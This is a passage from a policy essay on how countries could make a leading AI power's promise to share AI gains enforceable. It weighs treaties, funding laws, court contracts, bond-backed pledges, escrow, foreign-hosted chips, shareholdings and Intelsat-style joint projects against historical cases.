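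Senate approval protects a treaty less than the two-thirds vote suggests. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992, but a United Nations treaty notice, *United States of America* (2026), records its withdrawal, effective 27 February 2027. According to Just Security, an online legal journal, the mainstream view is that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. Lawfare recounts how President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan and President Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A senator sued over the Taiwan treaty, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Some scholars disagree with the mainstream view. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* describes an essay by Harold Koh, who denies that a president may unilaterally leave any international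 agreement, and an article by Jean Galbraith, who thinks a later president could rejoin on the basis of the Senate's original vote.

A president needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can leave it without Congress's approval. Congress can restrict this power, as it did in 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A similar law for a treaty on sharing AI benefits would make the promise much more likely to last. Suppose each presidential election has a one in three chance of producing a president who wants to leave. If that president can act alone, the promise has a 44% chance of surviving two elections. If leaving also requires Congress to agree, and each election has only a one in ten chance of producing both a president who wants to leave and a Congress that agrees, the chance rises to 81%.

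Even when a president cannot withdraw from a treaty, the president or Congress may still fail to pay what it promises, because a treaty cannot by itself release money from the American Treasury. In 2010 the United States signed a new funding agreement with Palau, a Pacific island state that lets the United States control military access to its waters. Congress gave Palau temporary sums each year but did not fund the whole agreement until 2018. It did better in 2024, when it approved $7.1 billion for Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands in a single law. Most of that money arrives over twenty years without a yearly vote. All three states provide something the United States wants every year, and its value depends on their location, which advances in AI will not change. A country that had already closed its research programme would have less leverage to prevent the repeal of a similar law.

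China's government cannot be voted out, so its promises are at less risk from a change of government than a democracy's. They are at least as much at risk from the country's growing power. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its legal system and freedoms for fifty years after 1997. Britain had the larger economy when they signed. By 2017 China's economy was more than four times the size of Britain's, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the treaty as a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. In 2020 China imposed a national security law on the city. Britain says China broke the treaty, which China denies. Britain had no court to take the case to, and it continued to seek trade with China.

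### A share of profits that needed the Senate

Governments came close to a scheme for sharing technology profits in October 2021, when more than 135 countries and territories backed a plan to change where the largest multinationals pay tax. The plan's Pillar One covers groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where these groups have their customers would be able to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

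An AI company with revenue of $400 billion and profit of $160 billion would have $120 billion of profit above a 10% margin ($40 billion), and would owe tax on $30 billion of that in the countries where its customers live. A country with 0.1% of the company's sales and a 30% tax rate could collect $9 million a year. That is not much, but it would grow with the company's profits. The country would collect it directly from a company that wants to do business there, so no foreign parliament would have to vote for the payment.

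The OECD (2023) estimated that in 2021 the plan would have moved $204.6 billion of profit from 106 companies and raised between $17.4 billion and $31.7 billion in extra tax. Poor countries would have gained the most relative to the corporate tax they already collect. They had negotiated some useful terms, such as a lower sales threshold for small economies.

But the treaty could not take effect without the United States. According to OECD Pillars (2023), a tax news site, at least 30 states holding at least 600 of 1,000 points had to ratify it. The negotiators allocated points by where the affected companies have their headquarters, which gave the United States 486 and left only 514 for all other countries combined. The rule was understandable, because a deal to tax American companies would have meant little if the United States rejected it, but it also allowed one-third of the US Senate plus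 one senator to block the treaty.

The direct cost to the United States was tiny. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports a congressional estimate of $1.4 billion in lost revenue in a single year, less than 0.03% of federal revenue. But about 70% of the profits that the plan might move came from American companies. *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that the proposal was effectively dead once Congress learned it would lose money. If so, D was small for the country but too large for the senators whose votes the plan needed, and a generous American majority would not have been enough either.

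As a concession while they waited, other governments had agreed in 2021 not to introduce new digital services taxes (national taxes on the revenue of large internet companies) for at least two years. Canada later went ahead with one and dropped it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. Lacey (2026) writes in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* that Trump has since threatened Britain with a big tariff over its own tax, and any country planning such a tax with a 100% tariff. A third country that taxed AI companies instead of waiting for a promise could expect similar threats.

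In May 2026 a senior Treasury official, Kenneth Kies, called the plan "dead", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026). Governments have chosen to start a new dialogue instead of reviving the treaty, with a progress report due by the end of the year, according to *TAX TAKE* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In the autumn they asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports. A separate UN tax convention would include rules on taxing cross-border digital services (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026), but the United States walked out of those negotiations in February 2025.

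### Suing a state that will not pay

International courts can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted their authority. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels against its government, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already withdrawn from the case and from its general acceptance of the court's authority. It vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. China similarly refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling.

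Dominant powers have occasionally paid compensation when no one could force them to. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which sank dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitration panel in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million, and Britain paid. The panel could not have enforced its ruling, but Britain had much to lose by refusing. It had the world's largest merchant fleet and did not want neutral countries building raiders for its enemies in a future war. It also had to defend Canada against an angry United States. The ruling gave Britain a definite sum with which to settle the quarrel.

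Trade law adds a penalty that the country winning a case can impose itself. Brazil won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 the WTO authorised it to retaliate. Brazil prepared tariffs and threatened to suspend American patents and copyrights. The United States kept most of its subsidies but agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and later another $300 million to end the dispute. Antigua also won a case, over online gambling, and was allowed to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. It never did, and years of talks produced no settlement. Antigua has about 100,000 people, and taxing American goods would hurt it more than the United States.

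The WTO route has since become much weaker. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States, under both Trump and Biden, has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses the first round can now appeal to a body with no members, which usually stops the ruling from taking effect. China and more than fifty other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese trade promise is somewhat easier to enforce than an American one. In either case, WTO rules would cover only a promise about trade, such as tariffs or market access, and not a pledge to give away AI profits.

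A country that wins a money judgment against another state still has to find assets it can seize. States have given up much of their immunity in commercial disputes, but courts generally protect embassies, warships and central bank reserves. In 2012 a hedge fund holding unpaid Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release two months later. The fund collected billions of dollars in 2016 because American judges had blocked Argentina from paying its other bondholders, whose payments passed through New York, until it paid the fund too. No foreign court has similar power over payments by the United States.

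#### The leader's own courts

American courts may therefore be the best placed to enforce an American promise. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the United States owed damages to savings banks after Congress passed a law that broke the government's contracts with them. In 2020 it ruled that health insurers could recover about $12 billion because a statute had said the government "shall pay" them, even though Congress had later refused to provide the money. The Treasury pays such judgments from a permanent fund, without another vote by Congress.

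A treaty would not give a third country this protection. The federal court that hears large money claims against the government cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty unless Congress allows it. A contract or a precisely worded statute would protect the country better. Foreign companies can generally sue in that court if their own country lets Americans sue its government, so the minister might ask Congress for a single authorisation of a long-term contract with a company the country owns.

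Such a contract would survive a change of president, since the judges and the debt would remain, and it does not depend on foreigners being strong enough to punish a breach. It may even survive a very large lead, provided the leading country's government still obeys its courts, which is not guaranteed. The Supreme Court also let the administration withhold foreign aid in 2025, and Congress could remove a court's power to hear a claim. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a similar contract with Beijing would add almost nothing to q.

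### Owing the money to investors

Donor governments can make their aid pledges harder to break by having bond investors rely on them, as they do through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm). Set up in 2006, IFFIm receives legally binding pledges from governments such as Britain, France, Italy and Norway to pay fixed sums, in some cases for twenty years or more. It sells bonds backed by those pledges, gives the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and repays investors from the donors' yearly payments. The first bond raised $1 billion, and by the early 2020s investors had lent about $8 billion.

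Suppose a donor pledges $50 million a year for twenty years. At an interest rate of 4%, investors would lend about $680 million against it today. If the donor stopped paying in the eighth year, health workers would already have used the vaccines bought with that money, and the loss would fall on the bondholders. These include central banks and pension funds, some in the donor's own country, and the government may want to borrow from them again. The facility leaves D unchanged but makes default much more damaging to the donor. Britain kept paying after it cut its aid budget in 2021 because it had no legal right to stop.

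The United States never joined, partly because Congress prefers to approve aid year by year. It supported Gavi with ordinary pledges instead. In June 2024 the Biden administration promised at least $1.58 billion over five years, but in June 2025 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop contributing.

If third countries could sell the leading state's promise to share AI gains to investors, they could get money before the lead had grown. The price would also help a minister in one of those countries judge how credible the promise is. For example, investors might pay $65 for the leading state's ordinary promise to pay $100 in ten years, but only $39 for its promise to share $100 of AI gains at the same date. If they expect to recover nothing after a default, these prices imply that the AI promise is about 60% as likely to be paid as the ordinary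 debt. The minister may know the leading state better than investors do, but investors have money at risk and no diplomatic reason to overstate their confidence.

A very rich leading country might no longer need to borrow, and could then ignore its credit rating. This is less of a risk for recipients than for investors, because recipients would keep what they had already received. Investors would therefore lend less against a pledge that extended far into an uncertain future. They would also find a fixed sum much easier to value than a share of unknown profits. Borrowing against a pledge can therefore make a moderate promise firm, but it can't turn a claim on an AI windfall into a large payment today unless someone else believes that the windfall will come and the promise will be kept.

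#### A guaranteed price

An advance market commitment uses a binding pledge to get a company to supply something that poor customers could not otherwise afford. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation completed agreements to provide $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors added $3.50 to the price of each early dose. The $1.5 billion was enough to cover this subsidy for about 430 million doses.

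The manufacturers had to build factories before they received most of the money, so they had to trust the donors to pay. The World Bank took over that risk by recording the pledges on its own balance sheet and undertaking to pay on schedule even if a donor was late. GSK and Pfizer signed in 2010, and an Indian manufacturer followed later. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine. Michael Kremer, an economist who had helped to develop the idea, and two colleagues estimated that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives, though some of these children would surely have received a vaccine later without the scheme. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that much of the subsidy went to companies that had already developed their products for rich countries.

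Governments could similarly commit to topping up the price of an AI service for rural clinics. The AI companies would then have a contract to enforce, so a president who stopped the payments would face American firms in court as well as objections from a recipient country such as Malawi. Médecins Sans Frontières's objection would be stronger here, because AI companies already have their models and could claim the subsidy for sales they would have made anyway. The contract also could not stop Washington from banning the export, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

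### Who would punish the leader?

Governments also make promises in public, hoping that breaking them will be embarrassing. Fearon called this tying hands. A leader who makes a public commitment creates a penalty that falls only on someone who breaks it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Voters may impose it at home, which adds to qP, and other governments may trust the country less in future, which adds to F.

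Voters seem unlikely to hold a government to its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to benefit. Voters would probably care a little more about promises to friendly countries, but the British example is not encouraging. In 2020 the British government decided to cut aid, breaking a manifesto promise from the election it had won a year earlier. About two-thirds of Britons told the polling company YouGov that they supported the cut.

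Foreign audiences notice broken promises. Patell and Guest cite an experiment by the political scientist Makito Takei, who surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024. The respondents read about an imaginary future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up, and half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Takei then asked how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. Since everyone read about a build-up, comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the broken commitment.

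For China, learning of the broken commitment lowered the average answer by 0.40 points, and the proportion who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91. The proportion likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, too small a change to rule out chance at the usual standard. People apparently judge a broken commitment less harshly when an ally breaks it, which gives a third country less reason to hope that America's allies would be outraged on its behalf if America broke a promise to it.

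Takei also asked whether respondents would want to work with the government concerned, whether they trusted it, and similar questions. Only three of eight comparisons showed a clear loss. F depends more on this kind of answer than on belief, because a country that distrusts the leader but still buys its AI has done little to punish it. The respondents were ordinary Americans, and the scenario they read told them plainly that the commitment had been broken. A real government would dispute that it had broken anything, which is easier if the promise is vague.

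An authoritarian government may be able to stake its reputation on a promise about as well as a democracy can. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens an American military base and then backs down. The respondents expected the empty threat to reduce the leader's approval at home by 27 percentage points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the result is poor evidence that Chinese or American citizens would object if their government failed to pay other countries a promised share of AI profits, because a leader who keeps money at home may look shrewd, while one who backs down from a threat looks weak.

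A very large lead would weaken the foreign audience's influence most, because the leader would need so little from it. Patell and Guest do not expect that influence to vanish, since even a dominant country might prefer to be admired, but they doubt that this preference alone would make a promise credible.

The minister might try to raise F by asking the leader to make the same promise to many countries in one agreement, so that defaulting on one would alarm the rest. The other half of the 2021 tax deal, a global minimum tax on corporate profits, shows how that can fail. The Biden administration helped broker it, and more than 65 countries began to implement it. The Trump administration then declared that it did not apply to the United States and threatened retaliatory taxes on countries that used it against American companies. In January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, 146 countries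 joined the United States in amending the agreement to exempt American multinationals.

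## Collateral, transferred assets and shared control

Treaties and public commitments leave the promised money with the leader until it is due, and they depend on others being willing to punish a default. The leader could instead put something valuable outside its control now, while it still needs other countries and they can still refuse to deal with it. Governments agree to this much less readily than they sign statements, but the minister would no longer have to guess who will be willing to confront a far stronger state in ten years.

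### A deposit the leader can lose

Even enemies have used escrow, in which an independent party holds a deposit that the promiser loses if it breaks its promise. In January 1981 Algeria's central bank held nearly $8 billion of Iranian money in an account at the Bank of England, and released it once 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran also placed $1 billion with a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against it at a tribunal in The Hague, and promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans won more than $2 billion. Iran stopped topping up the account properly in the 1990s, after the tribunal had dealt with most of the large claims.

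Iran was the weaker party, and the United States had already frozen its money. It is hard to find a dominant power that has made a comparable deposit. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might make one to reassure its adversaries. They see three difficulties: when to return the deposit, how large to make it, and how to stop the United States from taking it back by force.

If the holder returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date. Patell and Guest suggest returning it long after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give other countries a period of safety to catch up or negotiate. A promise to share benefits is easier to secure, because the holder can return part of the deposit after each payment. This doesn't work for a promise to share gains every year indefinitely, since the holder would have to keep a deposit for as long as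 the promise lasted.

The amount of collateral needed depends on the chance that the leader could seize it back. In the first worked example, the leader with a large lead gained 47 by defaulting on the 5% share and 2 by defaulting on the fixed payment. Suppose it has deposited collateral worth K and could seize it back with probability r. Defaulting would then lose it (1 − r)K on average, so the deposit is large enough only if (1 − r)K is at least its gain from defaulting.

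| Chance of seizing the deposit back | Deposit needed for the 5% share | Deposit needed for the fixed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 47 | 2 |
| 50% | 94 | 4 |
| 90% | 470 | 20 |

The leader has to make the deposit before its lead is decisive, when its gains are only 100. It could easily set aside 4, but a deposit of 94 would take nearly everything it had gained, and 470 would be impossible. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, but then the leader has to keep a second promise to continue adding to it. If its gains jumped from 100 to 1,000 within a year, it could refuse and lose only what it had deposited so far.

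A deposit of shares in AI companies would grow in value without a top-up. Shares worth 9.4 today would be worth 94 if they rose in proportion to the leader's gains, which would be enough if the chance of seizure were 50%. But a leader willing to deposit 9.4% of its AI industry might do better to hand over 5% of it and owe nothing further.

Seizing the deposit by force, even from a bank in Zurich, becomes more plausible if AI changes the military balance. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought (a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI), speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm all other military powers without bloodshed. Patell and Guest propose that the holder destroy the deposit as soon as it sees the United States attack an adversary, so that the United States would have to strike both the holder and the adversary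 at once. But missing a payment is slower than launching an attack, so a leader could recover the deposit first and default afterwards.

Destroying the deposit would also leave the recipient with nothing. If the holder gave it to the recipient instead, it would insure the recipient against default. With a deposit of 4 and a 50% chance of seizure, the recipient would get 2 on average after a default, equal to what it lost by making its concession. It could then accept the deal even if it were sure the leader would cheat.

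An honest leader can still earn interest on a deposit, so the main cost is the risk of losing the money unfairly. The holder might be biased, or might treat a late payment as a breach. If the chance of an unfair loss were 5%, a deposit of 4 would cost the leader 0.2 on average, and a deposit of 94 would cost it 4.7. In the earlier example, the leader gained 3 by paying 5 for a concession worth 8 to it, so it would probably accept the small deposit and refuse the large one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to the kind of escrow they have in mind, which would have to outweigh the gains from dominating its rivals. Depositing a few years' payments under a mineral contract would be a much smaller concession.

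### Chips on foreign soil

Patell and Guest think compute is a promising form of collateral. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Meanwhile, the chips would keep earning money for their owners, so the United States might be willing to leave them there indefinitely.

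American companies already plan to run data centres in Qatar for commercial reasons, and Qatar could in principle seize the chips if the United States broke a promise. But Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East and relies on the United States for its defence, so the United States retains some control over it. India would be a more independent host, but that independence would make the United States hesitate to put its best chips there.

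Chips also lose value quickly. If they lose 30% a year, a deposit worth 94 would be worth 46 after two years, when the leader may be more tempted to default. The leader would therefore have to keep sending new chips. It would also worry that the host might steal the models running on them and gain their ability to find software flaws or help design weapons. Running only older models there would reduce that risk, but the leader would get less use from the chips. Such a deposit therefore suits a leader that is short of electricity or building land at home and would want data centres abroad anyway.

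### Exchange in small steps

The two sides can deposit less by dividing the deal into rounds. Take the deal in which the recipient's concession costs it 2 and is worth 8 to the leader, which owes 5 in return. In each of ten rounds, the recipient delivers a tenth of its concession and the leader then pays 0.5. The recipient never has more than 0.2 at risk. The leader gains 0.3 from every completed round. If it skipped a payment with six rounds to come, it would save 0.5 but lose the 1.8 it would have gained from those rounds.

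The deal is weakest in the tenth round, because the leader has no later rounds to lose. If nothing else deters it, the leader will take the last part of the concession and keep its 0.5. A recipient that expects this will not deliver in the tenth round, and the deal can then unravel back to the first, as can happen with yearly cash payments to a follower in a technology race. A deposit of 0.5 prevents this, or a deposit of 1 if the chance of seizure is 50%. The leader then has reason to make the final payment, and therefore all the earlier ones. Dividing the deal into ten rounds cuts the necessary deposit to a tenth of what a single payment of 5 would need. The two sides can also avoid a known last round by renewing the contract for as long as both find it useful.

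Neither method helps much when the valuable part of the bargain comes at the end. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors by about 2003 and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until then. North Korea would allow full inspections before the crucial reactor parts arrived, and dismantle its old plants by the time the new reactors were finished. The freeze lasted eight years, though the oil often came late and the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the oil stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor within a few months.

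North Korea lost little when the deal collapsed because it had not dismantled anything important. The United States had spent about $400 million, mostly on oil, and had obtained a long pause in plutonium production. The steps limited what each side could lose by trusting the other, but the two sides never reached the most important exchange.

An AI agreement could begin with a country pausing its largest training runs in return for a year of payments, and leave the closure of its laboratories until much later. The leading country would have to wait longer for what it wanted, but it might accept the delay because moving in steps also protects it against a recipient that takes the money and continues its research in secret. The leading country should give money in the early rounds and hold back any model with dangerous capabilities, since it can't recover a model file if the deal breaks down.

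### Shares now instead of payments later

A country is in a stronger position if it owns 5% of an AI company than if the company's home government has promised it 5% of the gains. The government can break its promise by doing nothing, but to deprive a shareholder it has to freeze the shares, impose a special tax or force a sale, and it usually has to find a legal basis first. The company also can't easily exclude foreign shareholders from a dividend it pays on their class of shares. Owning shares also solves the problem that made the promised 5% so hard to enforce, because their value rises with profits.

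*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a scheme based on this idea. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20% of a company. Some shares would carry extra votes, and a company could reserve those shares for citizens of countries that accepted common rules for responsible AI. The US government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous products, but it would pledge not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

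Besides the pledge, Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy families, in America and abroad, to own shares too, so that influential people would lose money from an expropriation and oppose it. Multinational companies do something similar when they take on prominent local families as partners in a mine or power station in an unstable country. The AI company could also spread its data centres and model files across several countries, so that a government that seized the headquarters would not get everything.

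The scheme would bring foreign capital to the leader's AI companies, which need enormous amounts of it, and the United States would still tax their profits. Shares also give a country money without giving it the model, so this form of sharing spreads dangerous capabilities less than almost any other. Bostrom thinks rivals with a stake in an American company might race somewhat less hard against it, though he does not expect them to give up their own programmes at present. The leader would have to watch for foreign shareholders using their votes or board seats to obtain technical secrets. It could offer them non-voting shares, which would keep the financial benefit and remove most of the influence.

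#### Who could afford them

Many governments could already buy shares in listed companies such as Alphabet. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. But a government that pays the market price is making an investment, and the price already includes the profits that other investors expect. A government receives benefits beyond those of ordinary trade only if someone gives it shares, sells them below the market price or lends it the money on easy terms.

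Poor countries would need that help, because the 5% of OpenAI that the company discussed giving to the US government was worth more than Kenya's government spends in a year. Bostrom accepts that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, and suggests that charities, international funds or a UN body could buy shares for them. He defends the model by comparing it with a US government project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. On the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything), he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at 0.96. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that his model is a little less unequal than one that excludes 96% of the world's people.

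A global fund would do more for poor countries if AI companies or their governments gave it shares at the start. This is a form of the share-based windfall clause, and it has the same political difficulty because the gift has to come while the company can still refuse. The fund could hold the shares permanently and distribute the dividends by population. Its managers would also need protection against a majority of shareholders who preferred to reinvest all the profits for decades.

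#### How a government can take shares back

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1931 the Supreme Court applied this to a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had taken over. But a government can remove much of an investment's value without taking the investment itself. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing the taxes that Washington had threatened over the global minimum tax. These would also have applied to foreign investors, including state investment funds, but Congress dropped them after the other G7 governments conceded.

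China's record gives investors less reason for confidence. Most foreign investors in Alibaba own shares in a Cayman Islands company with claims on Chinese businesses, partly because China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies. In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and barred foreign capital from the industry. Shares in the largest tutoring companies lost around 90% of their value within the year. The policy had domestic aims, such as reducing the cost of raising children, and foreign investors had no effective way to contest it.

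### What happened to Russia's reserves

Governments can quickly freeze foreign assets held in their jurisdictions. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about €260 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, more than two-thirds of it in the European Union, according to *Immobilised Russian assets*, a release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Most of the assets in the EU are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

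The freeze has become more permanent. At first, every EU member had to agree to renew it twice a year. In December 2025 EU ambassadors agreed to keep €210 billion immobilised for the foreseeable future, using a procedure that needs only a qualified majority and bypasses the European Parliament. Euronews (2025) reported that they feared the United States might otherwise seek control of the money for a settlement with Moscow. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, notes in a legal analysis that the regulation still describes its measures as "exceptional and temporary".

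European governments have still not confiscated the reserves, though they have taken the extraordinary profits Euroclear earned on them. Belgium fought a plan to use the reserves for Ukraine in late 2025 because it feared the financial consequences and thought other members would not share the risk. The EU agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine instead (The Brussels Times, 2026). Four member states tried to revive the plan in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026).

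A third country that owned shares in American AI companies could likewise remain their legal owner for years without being able to sell them or spend the dividends. Few third countries will invade a neighbour as Russia did, but governments also freeze assets for other reasons. When the Taliban took power in 2021 in Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, the United States blocked about $7 billion of the country's central bank reserves. It later moved half of the money to a fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people. A recipient can reduce this danger by spreading its holdings across several countries' companies, but its shares in American companies would remain subject to American law even if it kept the certificates abroad.

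The same episode is encouraging for escrow. Russia has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, yet it has not recovered its reserves in more than four years. Its central bank has instead gone to court, and recently asked a Belgian judge to send a bailiff to collect documents from Euroclear, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). A deposit abroad can therefore bind a powerful state, at least one whose lead is not overwhelming. Belgium's worries show that a small country would want other governments to promise in writing to share the cost of American retaliation before it accepted a deposit from the United States.

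### Votes in a joint project

A recipient with votes in an AI project could help decide how the project shares its gains, instead of leaving that to the leader. The usual model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built the system alone, founded Intelsat in 1964 with its European allies, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions.

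Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so no decision could pass without it. The most important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes as well, so some European countries had to agree. If they withheld agreement for 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them by itself.

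The United States also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and it kept this promise even though it expected to lose by doing so. The agreement that took effect in 1973 limited the American vote to 40% and began transferring management away from Comsat, the American company that had run the system. This is one of the clearer cases of a leading state giving up control on schedule.

However, the American lead in satellites was shrinking, and everyone expected this to continue. The United States had accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and initial control, which let it choose the type of satellite. Other countries were in a stronger position at the renegotiation. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make a similar trade over AI if it expects its dominance to grow.

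Votes in Intelsat also gave members no power over other things they needed from the United States. France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their own satellite, Symphonie. The United States insisted that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat, and they accepted. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Similarly, a country with a vote in an AI project could still need an American licence to import chips.

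Intelsat served poor countries well for about three decades. It charged the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. The United States had supported this partly to win friends in the developing world during the Cold War. It had less reason to do so afterwards, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

#### An Intelsat for AI

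Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model in enough detail to test. It presents the proposal as a work in progress and says many of the details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders would together own 15%. Governments and companies could buy another 23%.

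The remaining 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models. Half of it would be divided equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.06% of the project. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or $11 per person. Kenya would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

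A third country would have little say in any of this. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The plan does not list dividends among its examples of major decisions, so American votes might be enough to reinvest all the profits. A third country should ask for the founding treaty to guarantee the payout and to prevent any majority from changing it without the recipients' consent.

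The founders would also revise the whole arrangement within five years of building artificial general intelligence, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The United States might then be at its strongest, the reverse of the timing that helped Intelsat's smaller members. Forethought's main safeguard is physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Bostrom suggests a similar system in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send regular signed messages, so no single country could stop them.

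Under these arrangements, the United States could lose the use of its most valuable machines in a quarrel with its allies, and it would have to trust several governments to protect models with military uses from theft. Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes because of American export rules. Forethought nevertheless lists reasons for the United States to join, such as sharing the cost of training runs that could reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade, attracting foreign researchers and securing first claim on scarce chips. These are reasons to work with countries that have money, talent or chip factories. They explain why Washington might grant the Netherlands a shutdown switch, but most third countries would still depend on the founders for their 10%.

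### Leverage that the recipient keeps

A recipient country that controls something the leader cannot replace depends less on a contract. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and factories mostly in Taiwan. Forethought suggests that chip-supplying countries could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, or to supply China instead, if it insisted on building superintelligence alone. It admits that such threats are far outside what anyone would consider today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all influence.

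China has already used a smaller chokepoint to protect an investment. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of the company's chips, and European carmakers began to run short of them. By late November the Dutch government had suspended its order, though the dispute over the company continued. A country would want a similar way to retaliate if Washington threatened to confiscate its AI shares.

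A country often shares control of such leverage with others. American companies supply important parts of ASML's machines, and in 2019 the Dutch government withheld a licence to export the most advanced ones to China after American pressure. The threat to stop deliveries also weakens over time, because a leader that already owns enough chips can run them for years and pay for factories at home in the meantime. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korean companies found other suppliers and began to make more of the chemicals at home. A chokepoint is therefore most useful before the leader has what it needs, and its best use is probably to obtain shares or a deposit in exchange for continued supply.

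Most third countries have no equivalent of ASML. They could form a coalition before negotiating, as Forethought advises America's allies to do. European countries improved their terms in Intelsat by bargaining as a group, though they had already found that they could not build a rival system. A coalition that pooled its chips could threaten to build its own models, perhaps through a joint company like Airbus, which several European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers. The leader would have reason to fear this even if the coalition was unlikely to win, since a hurried rival might neglect safety or sell its models to others.

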